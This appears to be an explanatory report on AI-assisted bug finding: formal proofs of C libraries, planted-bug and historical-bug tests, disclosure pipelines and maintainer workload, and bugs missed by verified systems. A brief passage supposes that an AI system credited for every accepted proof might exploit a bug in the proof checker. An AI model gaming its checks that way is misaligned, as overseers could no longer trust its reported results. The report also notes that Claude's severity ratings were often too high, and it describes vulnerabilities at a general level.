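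Other assessments also differ. Claude and Trail of Bits both rated the bug high, while libexpat's maintainer and Red Hat rated it medium. Red Hat's title for the bug mentions the worst outcome of a heap overflow, arbitrary code execution, in which attackers run their own instructions on the machine. On 22 June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded that it knew of no exploitation, and that an attack would be hard to automate but could give total control of the affected software. A statistical forecast in CIRCL's record, dated 21 September, put the chance of exploitation activity in the following 30 days at about 0.1%, lower than for almost 99% of the vulnerabilities it covers.

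None of these ratings takes the bug's age into account. A bug can survive for years because it does little harm, few people use the code, or it appears only under unusual conditions, and only the last of these fits libexpat well. CVSS also leaves out how many machines run the software, so a medium-severity bug in a parser that comes with Python and Firefox may matter more overall than a critical one in a program with a few hundred users. The rating for CVE-2026-56132 is consistent with a real fault worth fixing promptly, but the available records contain no sign that anyone used it in an attack.

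## Controlled tests of what proofs and other methods catch

A single bug like libexpat's can't show whether finding it required a proof. Controlled tests can come closer, because researchers know beforehand which bugs the code contains and can count how many each method finds. The proof project included one such test, with bugs planted in new code. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published another in December 2026, with real bugs that maintainers had already fixed.

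### Seven planted bugs

Claude wrote an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) in Rust for a subset of Python. It then used a tool called Verus to prove that the interpreter follows a specification of how CPython behaves. Researchers then planted seven bugs in the interpreter. The proof caught all seven, while random testing missed five.

Verus checks programs written in Rust. Microsoft Research uses it in a project that aims to make verification of realistic systems cheaper, since the work traditionally takes "heroic developer effort". Beside each function, the programmer writes what the function may assume about its input and what it promises about its result. Verus turns these statements into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that searches automatically for values that make a formula true. For a function *f* with assumption *A* and promise *G*, the solver looks for an input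 *x* such that

*A*(*x*) and not *G*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

If the solver shows that there is no such *x*, the promise holds for every permitted input.

Here is an invented example. Python rounds down when it divides whole numbers, so −7 divided by 2 gives −4. Rust's ordinary division drops the fraction and gives −3. For a positive divisor *b*, we can specify Python's quotient *q* of *a* and *b* by requiring the remainder to be at least 0 and less than *b*:

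0 ≤ *a* − *q* × *b* < *b*

Suppose someone plants a bug by using Rust's division. Dividing −7 by 2 then gives a remainder of −1, which violates the specification, so Verus rejects the function. Random testing would also find this bug quickly, because the result is wrong for every negative *a* that *b* doesn't divide exactly.

A different bug in the same function could be much harder to hit. Dividing −2⁶³ by −1 gives 2⁶³, which is one more than the largest signed 64-bit number. If the interpreter stores numbers in 64 bits, it needs a special case for that pair, and deleting the special case breaks only one pair out of 2¹²⁸. A tester that picks numbers uniformly would essentially never try that pair, though one that favours extreme values, as many do, might try it within seconds. The solver has to account for the pair either way, because the promise covers it.

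So random testing may miss a bug because of the particular test generator used. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) describes a real case in which a commenter's fuzzer failed to find a bug in Rust's regular-expression library because it had no oracle, an independent source of right answers to compare with. matklad wrote a new fuzzer, which found another bug in the same version and then the one in question. matklad calls this "very weak" evidence for fuzzing, because he knew which bug to look for. Planted bugs can be biased in the opposite direction, since someone who knows how the test generator works can easily plant bugs that it will miss, even unintentionally.

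The amount of testing matters as well. If a random program triggers a bug with probability *p*, the chance that *N* independent programs all miss it is

(1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ e^(−*pN*)

The project's separate comparison with CPython used 1.7 million programs. Testing with that many would almost certainly find a bug that one program in 100,000 triggers, but it would miss a one-in-a-million bug about 18% of the time and a one-in-ten-million bug about 84% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding a bug that a fraction *p* of programs trigger, testing needs about 3/*p* programs, so a bug that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many. Theorem Labs make this point about ordinary testing, and propose a technique for which the amount of testing grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. We can't tell from the score of two out of seven who chose the bugs or how long the testing ran, so it is hard to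 say how much better random testing could have done.

### Why the proof should catch them

The proof caught all seven planted bugs. If a bug makes the interpreter violate its specification, the changed program has no valid proof, so Verus must reject it unless Verus itself is faulty. The test therefore checks whether the specification covers the behaviour that the bugs changed.

A theorem can be true but useless. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from Cornish and colleagues (2026), who asked an AI system to formalise a deliberately false claim: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system declared *x* to be a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, the false claim became provable. A specification with an impossible assumption like this would accept any planted bug. Tolmach and Klaus also cite research in which specifications that language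 models wrote for Verus accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. The seven catches show that the interpreter's specification doesn't rest on an impossible assumption, at least around the code that the researchers changed.

They don't show that the specification is complete. If a specification covers a fraction *q* of all possible bugs, it will catch all of seven randomly chosen bugs with probability *q*⁷, which is about 5% when *q* is 0.65. So even if the seven bugs were chosen at random, catching them all would be just compatible with a specification that misses a third of bugs, and a hand-picked sample is weaker evidence. The proof would still succeed if the code had a bug outside the specification. For example, if the specification covers only a program's results, someone could make the interpreter a hundred times slower without breaking the proof.

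In *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, Regehr and Livinskii (2021) tested Alive2, which checks whether a compiler's optimisations preserve the meaning of a program. They distinguish false alarms, where a tool reports an error that isn't there, from missed alarms, where it fails to report a real one. Missed alarms were harder to test for because testing for them required pairs of programs that definitely behaved differently. To find such pairs, they made small random changes to programs, ran both versions and threw away the pairs that gave the same results.

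Planting bugs in a verified interpreter tests whether verification misses bugs, but not whether it rejects correct code. Such false alarms are common in this kind of work, because an SMT solver can fail to verify a correct program and a harmless rewrite can break a proof. If "caught" only means that Verus stopped accepting the program, a fairer test would also include harmless changes and measure how often Verus rejects them.

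A Verus proof also requires more trust than a Rocq one, because it relies on the solver, Verus's translation of the program into formulas, and the Rust compiler. Tools like these have bugs, and *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) mentions fifty that researchers found and fixed in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, by running it on randomly generated code. The paper calls bugs in a verifying compiler's code generator particularly insidious, because the compiled program can be wrong even when the source is correct and has been proved so.

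The comparison with CPython tests some of what the proof assumes. If the specification had the wrong rule for rounding, Claude could have proved that the interpreter follows that rule, and only a comparison with real Python would have exposed the mistake. OpenNET reports that the interpreter and CPython disagreed on 0.05% of programs, all of them known edge cases. If the proof is sound, the specification either differs from CPython in those cases or doesn't apply to them.

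None of the 1.7 million independent runs produced an unexplained disagreement, so we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.8 per million (3 divided by 1.7 million). This bound applies only to programs from this generator, which may rarely or never produce some of the programs people write.

None of this gives a detection rate for old C libraries. The planted-bug test started from a finished proof, so when one small change broke the proof, that change was the obvious place to look. Claude had no finished proofs of the libraries, so when a proof got stuck, the cause was not so obvious. The test is therefore better evidence that a finished proof catches later mistakes in verified code than that attempting a proof finds old ones.

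### Twenty-one historical logic bugs

In the December study, Anthropic researchers compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, which rarely cause crashes, in existing software. They found that the simplest worked best. One of the researchers, Nicholas Carlini, also worked on the library proofs.

*Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes the two most successful methods. In agentic code review, the model reads the source code and looks for flaws. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to argue that the program is correct and treats each place where the argument fails as a possible bug. The reasoning is similar to the library project's, but no proof assistant checks the steps, so the model can accept a false conclusion.

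The researchers tested the methods on 21 logic bugs that already had patches.

| Method | Bugs found, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 |
| Informal proof | 8 |
| Informal proof, with the invariants supplied | 21 |

Code review found 11 bugs and informal proofs found 8, but this gap is too small to rank the two methods. Even if code review found all eight of the bugs that informal proofs found, the three extra bugs would all go to the same method a quarter of the time if the methods were equally good. The two methods may also have found quite different bugs, so using both could find up to 19.

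Supplying the invariants made a much bigger difference, raising the number of bugs found by informal proofs from 8 to all 21. The model apparently struggled mainly to work out what the code was supposed to guarantee. But an invariant chosen with a known bug in mind can reveal much about where the bug is. In the bracket-counting example, someone told that the counter must never be 0 when a closing bracket arrives would hardly need a proof to find the missing check. Faisal gives no figure for code review with the same invariants, and that figure would help separate the value of the hint from that of the proof.

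In practice someone has to come up with the invariants, and models can do this only some of the time. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an AI agent read the code and documentation of more than 100 Python packages, infer properties that should hold, and test them on generated inputs. For example, the agent inferred that samples from one probability distribution must be positive, and found that the numerical library NumPy sometimes returned negative ones. It also reported that a function for the date of Easter sometimes gave a day other than Sunday, but the maintainers said this was intended, because of a difference between calendars. The agent produced 984 reports. The researchers reviewed 50 of them by hand and found that 28 were valid.

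Historical bugs are mistakes that programmers really made, but a model may have read about the bug or its fix in training, unless the researchers choose bugs newer than its training data. That could raise every method's score. Scores on known bugs can also understate a method's usefulness, because a run that misses the chosen bug may find others. Faisal says that the runs found 316 other bugs, of which 189 were already known or fixed, and that Anthropic is reporting the remaining 127.

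Both methods also found new bugs outside the benchmark. Code review found one in macOS that let a program gain privileges it shouldn't have, and another in Caliptra, an open-source project for chip security. Informal proofs found more than 100 errors in the part of the Linux kernel that checks whether small programs called eBPF programs are safe to run. They also found that for seven years the Rust compiler had accepted certain programs that read freed memory, although Rust guarantees that ordinary code can't do this. This also matters for proofs in Verus, which rely on the same guarantee. Carlini isn't a Rust expert, so he asked Rust experts to check the finding before he filed it.

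### Would reading the code have been enough?

The December results may underestimate how well a model would find bugs by reading the 123 libraries. A logic bug often breaks a rule that nobody has written down, but every reviewer knows that a C program shouldn't write past the end of an array. Suspected memory errors are also easier to confirm, because a reviewer can use AddressSanitizer.

There is direct evidence that models find many such errors without formal proofs. In February 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. According to SC Media's *Anthropic* (2026), the model looked for memory corruption and had access to fuzzers and other standard tools, so it did more than read the code, but it didn't need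 specially built test programs.

A later search with Claude Mythos Preview covered 281 open-source projects and produced 23,019 candidates. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) reports that security firms examined 1,900 of these and confirmed 1,726 as real bugs. That is about six confirmed bugs per project, with more than 21,000 candidates still to check. The proof project's "hundreds" could be as few as two per library. The two searches covered different code and counted different things, so these figures don't show which method finds more, but they make it likely that reading the code would have found a good share of the library bugs. The libexpat overflow is probably one of these, since Anthropic's records list it under the general search.

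Even the decompressor bug that needs a 20 MB input to trigger it might have been found without a proof. A model reading the code can notice an unguarded subtraction without running anything, but it would still have to work out whether the counter can reach zero.

A proof attempt has a clearer advantage in finding the last bug. A reviewer who has found ten bugs in a library doesn't know whether there is an eleventh, and the result of 11 out of 21 in the December study suggests that a model can easily overlook half of them. A finished proof rules out any further failure that the theorem covers. A careful reader might have been able to find any of the library bugs, but reading alone would probably have missed some, with no way to tell which libraries were free of bugs.

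No published comparison tests this on the 123 libraries. Such a test would involve giving a model the original, unpatched code and as much computing time as the proofs used, but no proof assistant, and counting how many of the same bugs it found. The computing time should be equal because proofs may help partly by making the model spend a long time on every line. Claude also had to read the code to prove anything about it, and may have noticed some of the bugs before it got stuck on a proof obligation.

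The closest published case, Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, concerns other software. Formal verification of critical parts of the Monad blockchain revealed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed at a setting called Ultracode. This shows that a proof can find bugs that a strong model overlooks, but we can't tell from this case how often the proof was necessary, because it leaves out the bugs that the model would also have found.

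## Disclosure to maintainers and the fixes that followed

Users remain exposed to a bug Claude found until four things have happened: Claude patches its own copy of the library, someone tells the maintainer, the maintainer accepts a fix into the original project, and users install the new version. Short news reports tend not to distinguish these steps. OpenNET's report that Claude prepared fixes for hundreds of errors covers only the first. EconoTimes also reports that Claude patched bugs during the work, but doesn't mention maintainers.

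Claude wrote those patches so it could continue its proofs. A maintainer may never see Claude's patch, or may prefer to fix the bug another way.

| Step | Bugs found during the proofs | All of Anthropic's bug-finding, to 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude patches its own copy | Hundreds of fixes (OpenNET) | Not counted |
| The maintainer gets a report | No figure in press reports | 5,087 |
| A fix lands upstream | No figure in press reports | 629 |
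| Users install the fix | No figure in press reports | Not counted |

The right-hand column comes from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, which covers vulnerabilities that Claude models found by any method. It doesn't list the proof project's findings separately, so its totals can't be used to fill the gaps in the middle column, but they do show what usually happens after Anthropic reports a vulnerability to maintainers. Of the bugs that press coverage links to the proofs, outsiders can trace only the libexpat bug from report to fix, and its link to the proofs is doubtful.

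### Which proofs are public

Lim and colleagues list 32 libraries with public proofs, about a quarter of the 123. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is releasing only part of the work. The release includes proofs about programs that Claude didn't have to patch, the specifications it failed to prove, and some trusted components that were not public before. These components presumably include things like the models of the processor and Linux. EconoTimes gives no reason for withholding the other proofs.

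If the release contains no other proofs, the public proof for a library such as zlib applies to the maintainers' own code, and Claude found nothing to fix in the part it covers. The other 91 libraries may not all have had bugs, because Anthropic may have left out some clean ones too.

Such a release would also leave out every proof that led to a patch. Anthropic has invited independent verification, and anyone with the computing power can run Rocq on a published proof to confirm that a program that needed no patch never crashes under the model's conditions. But outsiders could not do the same for a program that Claude patched, or see where the original proof attempt got stuck, so for now the evidence for the hundreds of bugs is mostly the project's own account.

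Some targets with unproved specifications may still contain bugs, and publishing those specifications lets other teams try to find out which.

### How Anthropic reports a bug

Under its coordinated disclosure policy, Anthropic reports a vulnerability privately to the maintainers and publishes the details after a fix or an agreed delay. The process starts with what Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls a candidate, which can be a crash or just a hypothesis that some code is vulnerable. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem, judges whether it is real and how severe it is, and writes a report for the maintainer.

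Reproducing a bug usually means running the program on a file that makes it fail. Some bugs found through the proofs would take more work. If a program fails only when Linux refuses a request for memory, the firm has to make that request fail on purpose, and the maintainer has to agree that such a failure matters.

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports (63%) directly to maintainers without an outside check, and according to the dashboard, these may include false positives. Some maintainers ask for unchecked findings to get them sooner. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes a free service that sends these maintainers reports straight from the company's strongest models. Anthropic selects projects for it by criteria similar to those of OSS-Fuzz, so many of the 123 libraries would probably qualify. The service is intended for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious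 bugs.

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger, which lets outsiders check later that it had recorded a bug before the details came out. For each finding, Anthropic writes a document *m* that gives the project, the location of the bug, a description and the steps to reproduce it. It then publishes only a hash of the document, a 512-bit number that a standard function called SHA-3-512 computes from the text:

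*h* = SHA-3-512(*m*)

Changing one comma in *m* produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover *m* from *h* or to construct another document with the same hash. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes *m*, and anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one in the ledger. A match shows that Anthropic had written that description by the time the hash appeared.

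The ledger makes mistakes harder to hide because Anthropic never removes a hash, and withdrawn findings stay in the list, marked as withdrawn. A hash doesn't show that the bug is real. It also doesn't confirm the "date committed" beside each entry, which comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash.

The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. An entry contains only the hash and a date until the maintainer hears of the bug. Once the report has gone out, Anthropic adds the status, severity ratings and date of discovery. It names the project and the type of bug only when the disclosure period ends, so the ledger could already include bugs from the proofs that outsiders cannot recognise. Even the full document has no field for how Claude found the bug, so outsiders could link a bug to the proofs only if the description mentioned them.

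The public part of the list is little help. The dashboard names fewer than 100 of the 230 CVE numbers that Anthropic's findings have received. Three of the 37 libraries that public accounts connect with the proofs appear there: libexpat, OpenSSL and FreeRDP, a remote desktop program. FreeRDP has 12 CVE numbers for 11 findings because one finding received two. Most of these are memory errors, but one lets an attacker bypass a login check and another lets a settings file run commands. Neither has to cause a crash, so a no-crash theorem about FreeRDP could be true with both bugs present.

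### More reports than fixes

Part of the growth between Help Net Security's 22 May counts and the November dashboard may come from a wider scope, because the May figures are for Claude Mythos Preview, while the November ones include other Claude models.

| Findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by them as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
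| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 629 |

The share of reports that led to a fix doubled, from 6% to 12%. But over those five months, the total number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of fixes by about three a day, so the number of reports without a fix rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At three fixes a day, maintainers would need about four years to clear that backlog, even if no new reports arrived. It could take much less time, because many of the reports are recent and some describe bugs that aren't real or that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic calls patches a lagging indicator because they take a long time to create.

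The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged also fell, from 91% (1,451 of 1,596) by May to 71% (3,635 of 5,087) by November. Anthropic links the number of replies to the higher volume of security reports that open-source maintainers now receive.

Anthropic counts a bug as "patched upstream" if a patch landed after the report went out, whether or not the maintainer replied. This definition is slightly generous, because the maintainer may have learned of the bug from someone else.

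Delays occur before bugs reach maintainers as well as after. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the rest were already known or not worth reporting, but Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them. The libexpat bug was reported ten weeks after it was found, and the fix became public about three weeks later.

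The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, but that rate may not hold for the more than 31,000 they haven't seen. Echo, a software supply chain company that compiled the May figures, pointed out that the reviewed candidates were unlikely to be a random sample. The 94% also includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

The November dashboard shows fewer reports than the October one because Anthropic discovered that many of its reported findings were duplicates and stopped counting them. The count of "hundreds of bugs" from the proofs might fall for the same reason.

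Review has often lowered Claude's severity ratings. Help Net Security looked at 27 findings that had received CVE numbers by May. Claude had rated eight critical, but only one kept that rating after maintainers and independent scorers assessed them. Ratings differed for 14 of the 27, and Claude's was too high in 13 of those cases. For example, Claude rated a bug in Temporal Server, which runs workflows for other software, as critical. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Neither the source code nor a failed proof shows who holds such credentials in practice, so the bugs from the proofs need the same assessment by people who know how the software is used.

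Nobody has published a count of users who have installed the fixes. According to the dashboard, an upstream patch may not be widely installed. In July, Echo surveyed more than 80 senior US security leaders, and 37% said the biggest barrier to improving their software supply chain security was detecting more vulnerabilities than they could fix. Echo sells products for this problem, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but the finding fits the slow spread of the libexpat fix.

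### The load on maintainers

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and AI systems can now produce bug reports faster than maintainers can read them. Reports that no human has checked take the least effort to send and the most effort to handle. In November 2026, GitHub and Microsoft described a pilot, Codename MDASH, that did more of the work before contacting maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects.

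That is about 16 reports per project. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 5% of the findings became reports. This is consistent with the 94% that Anthropic's partners confirmed, because the partners looked only at a selection of findings, while the pilot started from all the raw ones. The unreported findings may also include real bugs that were duplicates or too minor to report. Still, a maintainer who received the raw output would have had to sort through at least 20 findings for each one that the pilot reported.

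Google's OSS-Fuzz has found tens of thousands of bugs since 2016, and until recently the maintainers had to write the fixes. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes Google's attempt to reduce that work by adding a proposed patch to the report. When a fuzzer finds a memory-safety error in a C or C++ project, OSS-Fuzz passes the crash details and source code to CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind. The agent investigates several possible causes in parallel and writes a patch. Google tests whether the patched program compiles, avoids the original crash and still passes the project's functional tests. During the current beta, Google engineers also review each patch.

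Google automatically sends these patches to C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz, except those that opt out or restrict AI-written code. The recipients should include many of the 123 libraries. The system starts from a crash that a fuzzer has already produced, so the bug almost certainly exists. But it can't help with bugs that no fuzzer has triggered, such as the decompressor error that needs a 20 MB file.

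Google has also used AI models since 2023 to write and improve entry points. The proof project uses entry points as specifications, so better ones could extend both what its proofs cover and what fuzzers reach.

Some people doubt that maintainers should fix every old bug that an AI system can find. Keles, a testing researcher, filed more than 500 bug reports in a month, personally checking as many as possible. In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* (2026), Keles worries about having contributed to the late release of version 19 of the database PostgreSQL, and argues that a maintainer may do more good by building a feature that users want than by fixing a bug that billions of people have never hit.

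This objection applies to some of the bugs from the proofs more than others. Keles accepts that security is the best argument for finding bugs, because attackers will look for them too. That argument applies to the decompressor bug, even if nobody has ever come across such a file by accident. It is more reasonable to leave alone a crash that happens only when the system has run out of memory, at least in a program that the user can restart. Claude had to remove both kinds of bug to finish a proof, but a maintainer doesn't have to give them the same priority.

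### What a proof adds to a patch

A security patch usually comes with a test that runs the program on the file that used to crash it. Suppose a program copies *n* bytes from a file into a 100-byte buffer, and the crashing file has *n* = 200. A patch that rejects files with *n* above 101 will pass this test, and probably the project's other tests too. But when *n* = 101, the program still writes one byte past the end of the buffer. A proof that the program never crashes has to show that *n* is at most 100 at the copy, so it can't be completed until someone corrects the limit.

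Maintainers are often reluctant to change old code because users may depend on details of its behaviour. Claude got extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and such a proof addresses this worry. If the theorem shows that the program behaves differently only on files that used to crash it, the patch can't have broken any file that worked before, at least for the calls that the entry point makes.

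A proof that a patched program never crashes doesn't settle what the program should do with the files that used to crash it. Suppose a damaged file makes a decompressor's counter underflow. One patch stops with an error message, while another resets the counter to zero and carries on, giving the user corrupted data with no warning. Both patched programs end normally, so Claude could prove that either one meets a specification that only forbids crashes, and the maintainer has to notice that the second patch is worse.

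Keles argues that fixes are much harder to review than bug reports. A short example is often enough to confirm a bug, but the bug may have many possible fixes, from one line to several hundred. Choosing the simplest fix each time can leave the underlying cause in place and lead to a long series of further fixes. In libexpat, the maintainers stored the array's size in the structure that the parsers share, so later code can use the same correct value. A patch that kept the separate sizes and added a check before every existing write would also pass the proof, but a programmer adding a new write could easily forget the check.

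Rocq checks the proof, but a person still has to read the theorem's statement and the models it relies on. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. A maintainer who knows the library well can judge whether the entry point calls it the way real programs do, but may know nothing about formal models of RISC-V.

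A project may also advertise more than the theorem proves. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the field but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified". A maintainer who accepts a proved patch could truthfully say that one entry point no longer crashes on inputs under 64 MiB in the modelled environment. Users who see only the word "verified" may well assume that the whole library is free of bugs.

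A proof also goes out of date when the library changes. If the maintainers have added features since the version Claude verified, the patch may still apply to their newer code, but the theorem is still about the old program. The patch and an ordinary test for the crash are useful without the proof. To keep the guarantee, someone has to generate a new theorem statement for each release and get Claude, or another prover, to prove it.

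## What other teams found by proof, and what their proofs missed

Outsiders can check very little about the hundreds of bugs from October, but the record of other teams that did similar work on other software mostly supports the account, because their proofs also turned up old bugs. People later found bugs in some of the systems those teams had verified, and these cases show what the proofs about the 123 libraries may have missed.

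### A Lean model of CPython

The closest parallel is the Lean model of CPython. Andrews and Zhang had Claude Opus 5.5 work through version 3.15.2 function by function. Once a function's Lean copy has matched real Python in testing, the agent states a property the function should always have and tries to prove it. If the statement is false, the agent has to prove that instead. Such a proof shows that some case violates the property, at least in the copy, whereas a stuck proof would leave that unclear. A second agent then reviews the work and tries to break it.

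By 9 November, 4,071 functions had passed this review, and the work had produced 418 bug reports. Most describe minor faults, but about 55 describe bugs that let an ordinary Python program crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. The accepted functions make up only 16% of the code that has anything to check, so there are probably many more bugs to find. However, CPython's developers may regard some of the reported behaviour as intended.

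The early proofs were correct but often useless. Andrews and Zhang first asked for at least one theorem about every function, and a separate review rejected more than half of the functions it covered. One kind of theorem stated that if a function returns a number, the number is at least zero. A function that always crashes also satisfies this, because it never returns anything. The reviewing agent now checks whether a broken version of the function could pass each proof. In one file of 142 functions, none passed the first review and 135 passed the fifth.

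Even a strong theorem proved about a copy of a program can be false for the real program. The Lean copy of Python's fast JSON encoder assumed that every memory allocation succeeds, so a proof that relied on this was valid for the copy but not for Python. Andrews and Zhang therefore also test every accepted statement against real Python, which exposed several such proofs.

Other methods also find many bugs in C code of this kind. In *Systematically finding bugs in Python C extensions (575+ confirmed so far)*, a developer describes a two-week analysis of 44 extension modules totaling about 960,000 lines, apparently done without proofs. It found more than 575 confirmed bugs, about 140 of which the developer had reproduced from Python. Fourteen projects had already merged fixes. So a total in the hundreds, like October's, doesn't show that proofs were necessary.

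### Bugs in the Monad blockchain

Category Labs has better evidence on that question, because it gave some of the same material to Claude without a proof. The company builds software for the Monad blockchain, so it has an interest in making its own product look secure. But it reports mistakes in its own designs and code, and links to the chat logs for most of its trials.

Its main example is the rule that makes sure people can pay transaction fees. Monad accepts new transactions before it has finished executing earlier ones, using account balances that are currently three blocks old. To make this safe, it reserves up to 10 MON (the blockchain's currency) in each account for fees. If *b* is the balance in the last state that Monad has fully executed, it accepts pending transactions from an account only when

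total fees < min(10, *b*)

The property to prove is that every accepted transaction can pay its fee when its turn comes. As of June 2026, a transaction that couldn't pay would stop the block from executing and halt the chain.

Monad's first design checked after each transaction that the sender hadn't spent the reserve, but it didn't check other accounts. An account can let a contract act on its behalf, so one person's transaction can move another person's money. Suppose Alice has 12 MON and a pending transaction with a fee of 1 MON. Bob's transaction then triggers a contract that moves all of Alice's money elsewhere. Bob passes the check, but Alice can no longer pay her fee. The proof had to show that Alice's reserve would survive Bob's transaction, which the design didn't guarantee. Category Labs found the mistake while writing the Rocq proof by hand in 2025, before anyone had implemented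 the design. The company fixed it by checking every account that the transaction changed, except smart contracts.

The company later tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 would find this and three other bugs by review alone.

| Bug | Where it was | What first revealed it | Opus 4.8, without a formal specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve check covers only the sender | Design document | Proof about the design | Missed it |
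| A raised reserve counts too early | Design document | Proof about the design | Found it |
| Balance check ignores parallel execution | C++ code | Crash of one test-network node | Missed it in repeated trials |
| Read crosses the boundary between two arrays | C++ code | Proof about the code | Missed it |

The parallel-execution bug appeared after Category Labs had proved the design correct, because the C++ code differed from the design. Opus 4.8 didn't find the bug when given only the code and the design document. The company then supplied a formal specification of the function. The model produced a bogus proof sketch when asked for one, but found the bug when asked for a counterexample. As in the December study, where supplying the invariants helped so much, a precise statement of what the code should do seems to have mattered more than a finished proof.

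Category Labs confirmed the array bug using the rules of C++. The code used a pointer to one 32-byte array to read 64 bytes, running on into the next array. C++ doesn't allow this, even though the arrays are adjacent in memory, and a compiler may assume that it never happens. A small test program with a similar fault overwrote a number with 0, but its optimised version still returned the old value, 123. The test shows that this kind of fault can produce a wrong result, but not that Monad's own program ever did.

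Category Labs says a handful of trials on four bugs is too small a sample for definitive conclusions. Newer models may also have seen some of the earlier proofs in training. The misses on the last two bugs in the table are the most informative, because the company had never discussed those bugs with Anthropic's models.

*Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs*, which is unconnected with Monad, offers some support. It describes an agent based on OpenAI's Codex that wrote specifications for pKVM, the software that isolates virtual machines on Android. The agent found four previously unknown bugs, including some that could leak a virtual machine's memory or corrupt pKVM's own. Its specifications are executable C code, so they can be compared with the real system without a proof. Writing the specification still takes the most work, according to Category Labs' *from invariants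 to oracles*, because someone has to decide which properties matter and whether they capture the intended behaviour.

### Two bugs around a verified compression program

The program lean-zip compresses and decompresses files in the same format as zlib. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved properties of it. One of the main theorems, for data *d* of less than 1 GiB, is

decompress(compress(*d*)) = *d*

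lean-zip's proof that decompressing compressed data returns the original covers only files that its own compressor produced, and an attacker would send some other file. The proven property would also hold for a pair of functions that both return their input unchanged. But lean-zip's proofs also cover parts of the compression format, and Lean itself prevents most memory errors in code written in it.

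kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the program. Its author removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified, and had Claude fuzz what was left. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and completed 105 million runs. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they did find two bugs.

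One bug was in the ZIP archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. The reader took a size from the file and requested that much memory without checking it, so a tiny file that listed a huge size could crash the program.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To create an array of *n* bytes, the runtime requested a block of size

(24 + *n*) mod 2⁶⁴

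The extra 24 bytes hold bookkeeping data. If *n* is close to 2⁶⁴, the sum wraps around to a small number, and the program then writes past the end of a tiny block. A five-line Lean program reproduces the error, and Lean's developers had a fix pending when the post appeared. The proofs couldn't have caught it because they assume the runtime works.

The absence of memory errors in lean-zip's own code is good evidence for verification, since compression code in C has a long history of them. Similarly, an older study of C compilers, which kirancodes.me cites, used random testing and found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes but some in its unverified front end.

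People can disagree about whether such bugs count against a verified product. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* reported five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from CE Labs, which replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. These claims could both be true if the faults lay in unverified parts of the same libraries, but those faults could still expose users to attack.

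The tools that check proofs can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying a very short bogus proof of the theorem as checked, because of a bug fixed in a later version. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions another Lean bug, which did affect soundness, and recommends extra tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code. The October proofs use Rocq, so these bugs don't affect them. But an AI system that gets credit for every accepted proof might well exploit a similar bug in any checker, and nobody could find it by reading 180 million lines.

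### What had been proved about SP1 Hypercube

SP1 Hypercube, from Succinct Labs, runs RISC-V programs and produces a short cryptographic certificate that each run was correct, so others don't have to repeat the run. It represents each instruction as a set of equations. In October 2025, Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had verified 62 instructions in Lean against the official RISC-V specification.

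The following year, someone ran the official RISC-V test suite on SP1, which failed two of the 64 tests. One was for an instruction that SP1 had never implemented. The other was for JALR, which computes an address to jump to by adding a constant *c* to a stored number *r*. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) explains that the specification then requires the processor to set the last binary digit of the sum to zero. SP1 left out that step and rejected any sum that wasn't a multiple of 4. If *r* + *c* is 1001 in binary, a correct processor jumps to 1000, but SP1 rejects the sum.

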